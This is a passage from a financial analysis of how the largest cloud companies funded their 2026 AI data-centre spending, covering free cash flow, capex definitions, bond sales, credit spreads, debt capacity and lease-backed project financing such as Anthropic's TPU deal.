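Two of the items help show how much of the deficit might recur. One is a $5.2 billion payment of an old European fine over Android, which Alphabet won't pay again. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's quarterly filing for this payment. The other is a $3.2 billion increase in inventory. Alphabet has started to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs), and it has to pay for the parts before customers pay for the systems. Without the fine and the inventory increase, its free cash flow would have been about −$0.6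 billion.

There is more reason to count Alphabet's inventory spending than the fine. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet should recover this money when it sells the systems, but it will need a larger stock each quarter if sales keep growing. The spending also adds to the world's supply of compute, although it isn't part of Alphabet's capex. Even with the inventory spending and the fine added back, the four companies' combined free cash flow is −$17.7 billion.

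The timing of Amazon's Prime Day sale caused a smaller distortion in its figures. The sale fell mostly in the second quarter in 2026, but in the third in 2025. Amazon collects from shoppers at once and pays many suppliers later, so the earlier sale probably reduced its cash flow somewhat in the third quarter of 2026.

Meta's capex exceeded its operating cash flow a year ahead of its trend. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports capex of $34.9 billion for the quarter and free cash flow of $10.6 billion a year earlier. Capex rose 80% over the year, according to Fitzgerald, which implies that operating cash flow grew only about 9%, from $30 billion to $32.8 billion. Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Any part of the settlement that Meta had paid by the end of September lowered the quarter's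 operating cash flow below what its business generated, and the rest will reduce operating cash flow later.

Microsoft is the only one of the five companies whose operating cash flow still comfortably exceeds its capital spending. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and its free cash flow was more than $8 billion higher than that.

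### Four versions of capex

The companies define capex differently, and the differences are large enough to change the date when a company's capex first exceeds its operating cash flow. Alphabet counts cash paid for property and equipment. Meta also counts the principal it repays on finance leases, and subtracts this total from operating cash flow to get its free cash flow. Epoch AI's definition leaves out those repayments, so by that measure Meta's deficit was smaller than $2.1 billion. If the repayments were more than $2.1 billion, Meta's capex had not yet exceeded its operating cash flow.

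In calculating free cash flow, Amazon subtracts the money it received from equipment sales and incentives from its purchases before deducting them. Epoch AI deducts the purchases in full, so its figure for Amazon's deficit would be slightly larger. Fitzgerald, who wants to measure what each company added, includes finance leases and puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion. About two-thirds of that, $51.1 billion, was for AWS, the cloud business. Amazon's overall spending plan also covers robots and satellites, so its company-wide deficit is an imperfect measure of its AI spending.

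Microsoft's headline capex figure causes the most confusion because it includes new finance leases. The Next Web compared that figure, $37.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025, with operating cash flow of $35.8 billion. The comparison treats new leases as if Microsoft had paid for them in cash, and it puts capex above operating cash flow almost three years before Epoch AI's date for that crossover.

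Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion by the same broad measure, 30% more than a year earlier. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, the company said its cash payments for property and equipment had grown faster than capex because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total and there was a lag between receiving equipment and paying for it. For example, a chip that arrives in September and is paid for in November adds to capex in one quarter and reduces free cash flow in the next.

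About 75% of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from 50% a year earlier. 财联社 reads this as a preference for equipment that earns revenue quickly. It could also mean that landlords are paying for more of the buildings. More of Microsoft's leases are due to count as operating leases, so other companies' spending on construction probably accounts for some of its positive free cash flow. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking and 35% on data centres.

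### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

The companies' spending plans rose over most of 2026, even as free cash flow turned negative. If shrinking cash flows were holding the companies back, those plans should have fallen. Fitzgerald records what each of the four larger companies expected to spend in the calendar year.

| 2026 capex plan, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
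| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Amazon raised its spending plan in July, just after its small twelve-month surplus had turned into a deficit. Its capex in 2025 was $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio. By July, Alphabet had also raised its planned spending by $20 billion, and that month it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow. The increases surprised investors. Wall Street's average estimate for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, The Next Web reports.

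Microsoft, which has the most free cash flow of the group, was the only company to lower its plan in October. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late and said that demand still exceeded supply.

This pattern is fairly good evidence that financing did not reduce the four companies' spending in 2026. It is weaker evidence about how much they built, because higher prices for memory and other components accounted for part of the increase. The companies might also have raised their plans further if financing had been cheaper, and their guidance can't show whether they would have. The table omits Oracle, the weakest borrower of the five.

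The companies also have much of their planned spending left for the last quarter. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to reach its planned range. If its operating cash flow matches the $52.4 billion of the last quarter of 2025, its deficit will be between $11 billion and $21 billion. Meta had spent $85.8 billion and needs to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion. If its operating cash flow stays at the third quarter's level, its deficit will rise from $2 billion to between $16 billion and $26 billion. Meta expects higher revenue in the holiday season, which should reduce the deficit somewhat. The companies could also fall short of their ranges if suppliers deliver late, as happened at Microsoft.

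The companies have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft's closest figure is for the last quarter of 2026, when it expects capex of more than $50 billion. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment, according to Xinhua. Meta could then sell shares without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, which would remove one reason to limit its investment.

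Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was asked about the capital spending his growth plans require. He said that spreading it over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon didn't have that choice. He added, "We can fund this plan." Almost any executive would tell shareholders the same, but Amazon did leave its $220 billion plan unchanged after reporting the largest deficit of the four companies.

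### Alphabet's sources and uses of cash

A cash-flow statement also shows how a company covers a deficit. The next table uses OpenCapital's figures, taken from Alphabet's filings. The rows for other investments and outside money show what remains of the investing and financing totals after subtracting the items listed separately. Rounding and exchange rates explain small gaps in the sums.

| Alphabet, $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | January–September 2026 |
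|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 | 127.1 |
| Capex | −24.0 | −51.4 | −132.0 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 | −4.8 |
| Share buybacks | −11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividends | −2.5 | −2.9 | −8.2 |
| Other investments, net | −3.8 | −20.0 | −85.2 |
| Outside money, net of repayments | −3.9 | 32.4 | 123.9 |
| Change in cash | 2.1 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's operating cash flow covered its capital expenditure and left $24.5 billion, more than half of which the company paid to shareholders.

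A year later, the company had stopped buying back shares, and its capex exceeded the cash it earned. It raised a net $32.4 billion from outside, mostly by selling bonds and new shares. It needed only $12 billion of that to cover the capex shortfall and the dividend. Almost all the rest went into other investments, a category that includes securities and stakes in other companies.

The difference was even larger over the first nine months of 2026, when Alphabet raised about $124 billion, far more than the $13 billion it needed to cover its capex shortfall and dividends. It added $25.6 billion to its cash and put $85.2 billion into other investments. Some of those investments may support AI construction indirectly, for instance if a company in which Alphabet owns a stake rents computers from Alphabet. Any securities among them are a form of savings, since Alphabet could sell them later.

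The table also shows that a company's cash can rise while its free cash flow is negative, because free cash flow leaves out the money the company raises. Alphabet's cash rose by $17.9 billion in the quarter for which it first reported negative free cash flow. Fortune (2026) made a common mistake when it covered that report in July, saying that less cash had entered the company than had left it.

### Savings, buybacks and dividends

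A company can stop buying back its shares before it has to borrow or sell new ones. This is usually the easiest saving, because investors do not treat buybacks as a promise. Alphabet spent $11.9 billion on buybacks in the third quarter of 2025, $5.5 billion in the fourth, and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. The $11.9 billion would have more than covered its latest quarterly deficit, but Alphabet has no buybacks left to cut. Its quarterly capex has risen by more than $27 billion since the third quarter of 2025, over twice the quarterly saving from ending buybacks.

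Alphabet would free up less money by cutting its dividend. It pays about $2.9 billion a quarter, a third of its deficit, and investors tend to see a dividend cut as a sign of distress. Microsoft has more room to redirect money from shareholders. If it had stopped all payments to them, it could have spent another $18.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter, about two-fifths of its reported capex, without drawing on savings or raising money.

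Meta could also draw on its $82 billion of cash and securities, which would cover its third-quarter deficit almost forty times over. But its plan implies a deficit of $16 billion to $26 billion in the last quarter of 2026, which would use between a fifth and a third of that sum. Meta would also want to keep a good part of the money for emergencies, so its savings could replace outside funding for perhaps a few quarters.

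Contracts limit how quickly a company can cut spending to protect its cash reserves. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, about five times its operating cash flow over the previous twelve months. These commitments cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights over several years. Alphabet could still order less for later years, but it must pay for much of what it has already ordered, whatever happens to interest rates. If borrowing became more expensive this winter, it would probably take many months to affect Alphabet's capital spending.

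### Needing money and running short of it

A large deficit is evidence that a company found the money to cover it. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operating cash flow in a year. If it had been unable to draw on savings or raise funds, its capex would have stopped at about $168 billion, and its free cash flow would have been close to zero.

The accounts of a company that has run out of funding should look more like that second case. Its capex would rise and fall with its operating cash flow, its free cash flow would stay near zero, and it would report unfilled orders and idle sites while its savings dwindled. None of the four larger companies fits this pattern. Three had spent well beyond their own cash or were about to, and the fourth had cash left over and was waiting for deliveries. Oracle also spent far more than it earned, so lenders had not refused it up to May 2026.

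Cash flows show how often the companies must now go back to investors for money. In 2024 a hyperscaler could have ignored a bad year in the bond market. A company with Amazon's deficit now needs about $40 billion a year from savings or investors to keep building at its present rate, and more if capex rises as planned in 2027. Cash flows show little about what the outside money cost or whether managers would have built more if it had been cheaper. Alphabet's accounts would look much the same if it had paid half a percentage point more on its bonds.

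## Money raised in bond, loan and share markets

Between January and October 2026, the five hyperscalers sold $182 billion of bonds in the United States. That was almost twice the total for 2025 and more than ten times the total for 2024, according to Atkins's *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026). They also borrowed in euros and other currencies, and two of them sold large amounts of new shares. The terms investors asked for are better evidence than these totals of whether money is becoming scarce.

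### Amounts by company

| 2026, $ billion | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 | |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 | up to 84.75 |
| Meta | 25 | | |
| Oracle | 25 | | 20, and 10 more announced |
| Microsoft | 25 | | |

The bond figures for the first four companies come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco. *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Microsoft also announced a $25 billion bond sale on 30 October. It was the company's first investment-grade bond sale in the United States for more than nine years, according to Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Brill was therefore wrong to write at the end of November that Microsoft was the only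 major hyperscaler that had not issued debt during the year. Brill's list probably dates from before the sale. The totals also support the sale, since Brill's four dollar figures add up to $158 billion, and adding Microsoft's $25 billion brings them within $1 billion of Atkins's total.

The bonds in the table total $254 billion. Goldman Sachs put the five companies' bond sales at $296 billion by 8 November, including $67 billion in a single week, according to 财联社's *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Two bond issues that Oracle and Alphabet announced around the start of November could account for about $17 billion of the difference, and Goldman may define the companies' bonds more broadly.

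Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale provided less money for data centres than its size suggests. According to FactSet, $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as capital spending on AI. The other $40 billion is a programme for selling shares gradually on the stock market, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares. The programme saves Alphabet's own cash only as it sells those shares.

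Oracle relied more on shares than it had planned. Its July funding plan for the fiscal year to May 2027 implied about $20 billion of debt and $20 billion of shares. By early November it had sold the $20 billion of shares and announced another $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of floating-rate notes, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The new shares and notes would complete the $40 billion plan about seven months early, with three-quarters of the money coming from shares. Myers and Majluf's theory would predict this reliance on shares for a company with little capacity left for safe debt.

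Amazon has not yet borrowed from the $80 billion credit line described in press reports. According to ServerNews, which cites Amazon's SEC filing, the credit line would finance equipment deliveries between the first quarter of 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The amount depends on what Amazon orders and at what price, up to about $80 billion. Spread evenly over the seven quarters, the maximum would be about $11 billion a quarter, a seventh of Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon also had $20 billion of ordinary bank credit lines at the end of September, including $5 billion under a one-year agreement.

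### The AI share of the bond market

In its November 2026 financial stability report, the US Federal Reserve used a broader measure of debt tied to advanced computing, which includes borrowing by companies other than the five hyperscalers. This debt passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

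The fund manager Vanguard puts the share much lower. The five hyperscalers accounted for 11% of American investment-grade bond sales in the first seven months of 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Vanguard counts only these five companies and compares them with all issuers, including banks. Even so, their share is up from 2% in 2024 and 6% in 2025.

Further growth in AI-related borrowing is harder to absorb now that it makes up 31% of nonfinancial investment-grade issuance. If it doubled again while other companies' borrowing stayed the same, its share would rise to 47%. When the share was 6%, a doubling would have raised it only to about 11%. Bond buyers who wanted a balanced portfolio could ignore the first doubling, but they would have to change their holdings considerably to accommodate the next one.

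People in the market have become more worried about AI. In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks could threaten the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty named AI, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring, according to the percentages in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They mentioned uncertain returns on capex and the risk of a fall in AI shares. The sample is tiny, and the survey asked about threats to the financial system rather than willingness to lend, so a fund manager could consider AI a serious risk and still buy Microsoft's bonds.

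### How scarce money affects prices

Investors usually measure credit spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A spread compensates investors for the risk of default, but it can also rise because a company is selling more bonds than its usual buyers want. Comparing AI borrowers with other companies helps tell the two causes apart, because a fear of recession should raise nearly all companies' spreads, while a surplus of AI debt should mostly raise those of AI borrowers.

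The new-issue concession is the extra yield a company has to offer on new bonds compared with its existing ones. If its existing ten-year bonds yield 5.50% and it has to offer 5.60% on new ones, the concession is 10 basis points. Both bonds carry the same risk of default, so the concession mainly reflects the difficulty of finding buyers for so much debt at once.

Investors can also insure a bond against default with a credit default swap. At a price of 275 basis points, insurance on $10 million of debt costs $275,000 a year. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price would be fair for a default risk of about 4.6% a year (2.75 divided by 0.6). The true risk is probably lower, because sellers want a profit. Banks that have lent to a company's projects may also buy the insurance to reduce their exposure, which raises its price even if the company's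 prospects are unchanged.

A fall in the share price after a spending announcement is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because the announcement usually contains other news. But it also directly affects financing, because after a 12% fall a company has to issue almost 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

### Prices from October to early December

| Reading | Level | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
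| Average investment-grade credit spread | High 70s of basis points | End of November |
| Microsoft's new 10-year bond, credit spread | 65 basis points | 29 October |
| Microsoft's new 30-year bond, credit spread | 95 basis points | 29 October |
| Highest concession on AI bond sales | 18 basis points | Early November |
| Default insurance on Meta | 116 basis points | Late October |
| Default insurance on Oracle | About 275 basis points | Late October |
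| Yield on bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave | 15% | Early November |
| Alphabet's shares after its results | Down 12% in after-hours trading | End of October |

Most large companies could still borrow at rates only slightly above the government's. The average spread was in the high 70s of basis points, according to Brill, who found that the AI bond sales had no effect on the broader market. In November, the Federal Reserve found that investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report and were below their long-run median, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). Spreads on riskier companies' bonds had risen slightly.

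Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September fund managers were bidding eagerly for bonds from insurers and drug companies but wanted generous concessions from hyperscalers. They worried about how much more the hyperscalers would borrow and how hard that was to predict, though they did not expect defaults. According to the bank BNY, Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete a bond sale in August.

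By November the highest concessions on AI deals were 18 basis points, which Goldman considered close to junk-bond levels, according to 财联社. Goldman also thought credit spreads were more likely to widen than narrow before December. The five companies had borrowed faster than Goldman expected, and by early November they had passed its September estimate for the whole of 2026, which was about $260 billion judging by the growth rate Reuters reported.

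Even Microsoft, which has the highest credit rating, seems to have paid a concession of this size. One of its older bonds, due in 2057, yielded 74 basis points more than government bonds that week, while its new bonds due in 2056 offered 95 more, according to Atkins. The gap of 21 basis points probably overstates the concession, because the older bond pays a lower interest rate and trades well below its face value, which limits what a buyer could lose in a default. The older bond's spread had widened by about 15 basis points since the start of October.

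Banks first offered Microsoft's 40-year bonds at up to 1.35 percentage points above government bonds. Comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower credit ratings, paid about the same, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Banks often start with a high yield and lower it as orders arrive. The 40-year bonds ultimately paid only about a tenth of a percentage point more than the 30-year ones, which implies a spread of a little over one percentage point over government bonds. Orders were more than four times the amount on sale, according to Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026).

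These concessions are large for the bond market but small relative to the cost of a data centre. At Epoch AI's prices and a 7% cost of capital, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $7.7 billion a year. Adding 18 basis points to the cost of all the capital would raise that by about $46 million a year, or 0.6%.

Government yields have added far more to the cost of borrowing than credit spreads have. Microsoft paid 3.3% on ten-year bonds in 2017, including a spread of 0.85 percentage points. In October 2026 it paid 5.55%, but the spread was only 0.65 points. The whole increase came from the government yield, which doubled from about 2.45% to 4.9%. If the required return rose by the same 2.25 percentage points, the yearly cost of the gigawatt would rise by about 8%.

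The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the recent rise in long-term government yields to higher inflation and growing worries about public debt. AI may also be contributing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI investment increases demand for capital and may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. If so, hyperscalers raise borrowing costs for everyone, and their credit spreads, which measure only the premium over government yields, understate the full cost of their own borrowing.

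The effect on other borrowers has been hard to detect in Europe. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. She added that the bank's analysts had found only small, temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on government yields.

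Weaker companies paid much more. Insuring against a default by Oracle cost more than twice as much as insuring against one by Meta, and about three and a half times the average investment-grade spread. CoreWeave had issued bonds at 9.67%, and by early November investors wanted a yield of 15% to hold them, according to ServerNews. CoreWeave still pays the original rate on those bonds, but it would presumably have to pay close to 15% on new ones. A gigawatt that costs $8.3 billion a year at 9.67% would cost $9.8 billion at 15%, over a sixth more.

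Alphabet's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading after it reported negative free cash flow, a larger fall than Meta's 7% after similar news. After-hours trading is thin, and some of the fall may reflect concern about the business rather than objections to the spending, because Alphabet's operating cash flow also dropped that quarter. Alphabet left its capex plan for the year unchanged in those results, so its managers had not yet cut it in response to shareholders. The fall makes another share sale less attractive to them.

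### Limits on holding one company's bonds

Limits on how much a fund can invest in one company may prevent a manager from buying more of its bonds, even if the manager trusts the company. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, an American mutual fund that calls itself diversified must, for three-quarters of its portfolio, invest no more than 5% of its assets in any one company. Many bond managers set stricter limits so that losses on one company can't ruin a year's results. According to Reuters, managers were reconsidering their limits in September because of the volume of AI debt.

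Suppose the funds that buy a company's bonds have a total of $4 trillion, and each puts no more than 2% of its money into one borrower. Together they can hold $80 billion of the company's bonds. If they already own $65 billion and the company sells another $25 billion, they can take only $15 billion. The other $10 billion has to go to buyers who don't normally want such bonds, and they will ask for a higher yield. In practice, funds have different limits and reach them at different times, so the yield rises gradually. When the yield rises as a company borrows more, its investment starts to depend on how much cash it earns itself, according to Kaplan and Zingales's algebra.

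Such limits may help explain why Microsoft's sale attracted so many orders. The company had not sold a new dollar bond since 2017, so funds should have had plenty of room to buy. Orders for bonds from Amazon, a frequent borrower, fell from 3.2 times the amount on sale in March to 2.5 times in July, according to FactSet. Orders are an imperfect guide to demand, because investors often request more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. Even without such limits, a rare borrower with a better rating would attract more interest.

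Companies can get around the limits by selling bonds to new groups of buyers. American technology companies had only about €40 billion of bonds outstanding in the euro area, but they accounted for almost 10% of new bond sales there, according to Arise TV's *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market*. Amazon and Alphabet had become the region's largest corporate borrowers of the year. Alphabet's latest euro bonds pay between 3.7% and 5.25%, compared with 4.85% to 6.35% on Microsoft's dollar bonds. However, a company that earns mainly dollars gives up much of that saving if it hedges against exchange-rate changes. Companies can also borrow through lease and project companies, because those bonds carry a different name.

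Funds that follow a bond index buy each company's bonds roughly in proportion to the amount outstanding, so they automatically lend more to a company that borrows more. This makes the market less likely to run out of buyers suddenly, but it also means many savers are lending more to hyperscalers without having decided to.

### How much more the companies could borrow

According to Brill, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, or about $1.13 of extra debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA. That ratio falls within FactSet's downgrade range of 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA for the four larger companies, but the two are not directly comparable because rating agencies use a company's total debt minus its cash.

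FactSet put the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion in mid-2026. Suppose their combined EBITDA is $800 billion a year and they hold $300 billion of cash and securities. These round figures are assumptions, but they fit FactSet's finding that debt was roughly equal to or below EBITDA at four of the five companies.

| Five companies together, $ billion | Threshold of 1.0 | Threshold of 1.5 |
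|---|---|---|
| Highest net debt on EBITDA of 800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Net debt now (700 of debt less 300 of cash) | 400 | 400 |
| Room for further borrowing | 400 | 800 |

How much more the companies can borrow before reaching the debt thresholds depends heavily on whether earnings keep growing. Every extra $100 billion of EBITDA adds $100 billion to $150 billion of borrowing room. If net debt kept growing by $1.13 for each extra dollar of EBITDA, the companies would reach the lower threshold only after EBITDA had risen by about $3 trillion, and they would never reach the higher one. If EBITDA stopped growing and they borrowed $200 billion a year, they would reach the lower threshold in two years and the higher one in four.

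The pooled figures overstate how much Oracle, the weakest of the companies, can borrow. Much of the $400 billion is available only to companies with stronger credit ratings, such as Microsoft, which need it least. Oracle's debt is much higher relative to its EBITDA than the other companies'. After one more downgrade by S&P, many funds that buy only investment-grade bonds would have to stop buying Oracle's, and some would have to sell those they already own. FactSet warned in July that even a cut by Moody's to S&P's level, which is still investment grade, would probably push down the prices of Oracle's bonds.

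EBITDA also makes a company with a lot of AI chips look financially stronger than it is, because it leaves out depreciation even though the company must replace its servers every few years. This mattered less when most capex went on buildings. The five companies also had about $820 billion of lease commitments that did not yet count as debt. If rating agencies treated half of that as borrowing, the companies would have no room left to borrow below the lower threshold.

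Reaching a threshold would not cut off funding. A company with one of the top ratings that lost a notch would pay a slightly higher spread but could still borrow in the same market. Oracle still raised money in the autumn after S&P cut its rating in July, although mostly by selling shares. Agencies also consider more than one ratio. S&P's reasons for the cut included Oracle's negative free cash flow and its dependence on a few customers.

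### Dearer debt and the pace of building

Brill argues that the pace of AI construction depends partly on whether bond markets stay receptive. That is surely true if the markets close altogether, but higher yields are weaker evidence that building has already slowed, because they can have two causes. Lenders may have become less willing to lend, in which case borrowing falls, or companies may want to borrow more, in which case it rises. In 2026 hyperscalers' dollar bond sales almost doubled as their concessions rose, which mainly fits the second explanation.

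The totals don't rule out the possibility that lenders became more cautious at the same time and that companies would have borrowed even more on the terms of 2025. Still, some of the caution comes from investors waiting for a better price. Brill's firm, Invesco, is keeping money in reserve to buy AI debt as it gets cheaper, and Loren Moran, a fund manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that investors still had cash but increasingly preferred to use it elsewhere. This money should return to AI borrowers at a somewhat higher yield. Brill has an interest in higher yields as a buyer, though Invesco may also own bonds that would lose value if yields rose.

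A rise in yields also takes time to affect construction. Companies have already ordered much of their equipment, and interest on most existing bonds is fixed, so a company pays the new rate only on what it borrows next. If expensive debt did slow construction, it would affect new orders and projects without a committed customer first, and the number of data centres that open only later.

Between October and early December, none of the five providers is known to have withdrawn a bond sale, accepted much less money than it wanted, or cut its spending plan because of the cost of finance. Any of these would be more direct evidence that financing limits construction. Microsoft lowered its capex plan in October, but it blamed late deliveries and sold $25 billion of bonds the next day. Smaller developers have had a harder time. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors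 big concessions to complete its financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It got the money, so in this case the higher cost of finance reduced CleanSpark's profit.

A developer will abandon a project if borrowing becomes too expensive. Suppose a neocloud can sign a customer whose rent would give it a return of 12% on a new data centre. It would build if it could borrow at 9.67%, but not at 15%. If it did not build, the customer might rent from Microsoft, which can borrow for ten years at less than 6%. If Microsoft has a site and power available, the industry builds about as much as before, and the neocloud's high borrowing costs change only who owns the data centre. If only the neocloud has a site with power, that power goes unused and the industry builds less.

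## Leases, project companies and guarantees in individual deals

Some companies that build AI data centres could never borrow billions of dollars on their own credit, so they find a tenant first. Lenders then finance construction because they expect the tenant, or a richer company backing it, to pay the rent for many years. Where such deals work, a builder's weak credit need not limit how much it builds.

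### How a lease pays for construction

A developer starts with a site, a power connection and permits. It signs a tenant to a long lease that begins when the building is ready. It then sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns the site and the lease and has no other business. The SPV borrows the money for construction. Once the tenant moves in, its rent pays the interest and repays the loan over time, and the developer keeps what is left. The building is the lenders' collateral, so if the payments stop, they can seize it and look for another tenant.

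Many deals add a backstop, in which a financially stronger company promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if the tenant defaults. That company supplies no cash at the start and may never have to pay.

Suppose Quarry, the invented cloud company, agrees to rent a one-gigawatt building for $1.5 billion a year. The building costs $12 billion, excluding chips. Lenders want the rent to exceed the loan payments by a quarter, so the SPV can pay them up to $1.2 billion a year. It must repay the whole loan in equal yearly payments before the lease ends.

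| Lease and interest rate | Loan, $ billion | Developer's own money, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years at 7% | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 15 years at 9% | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 years at 7% | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Cutting five years from the lease reduces the loan by twice as much as adding two percentage points to the interest rate.

The law firm Clifford Chance, which works on these deals, says in its briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that the credit rating of a data-centre bond is in substance a rating of the lease. Rating agencies give little or no weight to extensions that the tenant can decline, and they do not accept leases that let the tenant leave whenever it likes. They prefer leases under which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, because the rent then works like a fixed bond payment. Good drafting can raise the rating only up to a ceiling that depends on the tenant's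 own credit and any guarantee of the rent.

Two other contracts have a similar use. In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer agrees to pay for a minimum quantity of a product, such as chips or electricity, even if it later doesn't want that much. The supplier can use that promise to borrow money for a factory or power plant. In a residual value guarantee, a company promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount on a future date. If it guarantees that a campus will be worth at least $10 billion in ten years and the campus turns out to be worth $7 billion, the company pays the $3 billion difference, unless the guarantee caps its payment at less. EconoTimes reports that chip makers give such guarantees on GPUs so that smaller companies can borrow against the chips they buy.

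### Anthropic's chips

The best-documented example is a build-out by Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt to the plan, with about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings. Investors agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

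An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The chip company Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, backs two of the debt's three tranches.

| Tranche | $ billion | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repayment |
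|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the SPV owed $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $4.5 billion on B, and the used racks sold for $8 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get the $8 billion plus $12 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's loss therefore depends heavily on the price of second-hand chips.

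The A2 lenders accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders did. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year while the whole amount is outstanding. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to investors, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first and would have accepted a lower rate than the B lenders even without the backstop.

That bound covers only the interest saving. If investors would not have lent the $30 billion at any reasonable rate without Broadcom's backstop, the backstop was worth far more to Anthropic than $660 million a year. Some investors will rely on Anthropic and its racks alone, as those in the B tranche do, but that tranche is only 13% of the debt.

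A higher interest rate would probably not have stopped the project. If the SPV repays the A2 tranche in five equal yearly payments, each comes to about $5.7 billion at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%, an increase of 8%. Anthropic's ability to pay was a much bigger uncertainty. When it announced the plan, payments on A2 alone would have taken more than three-fifths of its revenue. By May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, and the same payments would have taken about an eighth. Lenders who signed early were counting on Anthropic's growth, Broadcom, or both.

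The lenders release their money in about 16 stages over just over a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Once the lenders had committed the money, the project's pace depended on how fast suppliers could deliver the racks and developers finish the halls.

### Five sites with Google behind the rent

Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, will rent space for these systems at five sites and supply it to Anthropic. At each site, a separate project company borrows the construction money and owns the building. Google protects the lenders against some of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The last column shows the debt divided by the capacity.

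| Site | Developer | Megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per gigawatt, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
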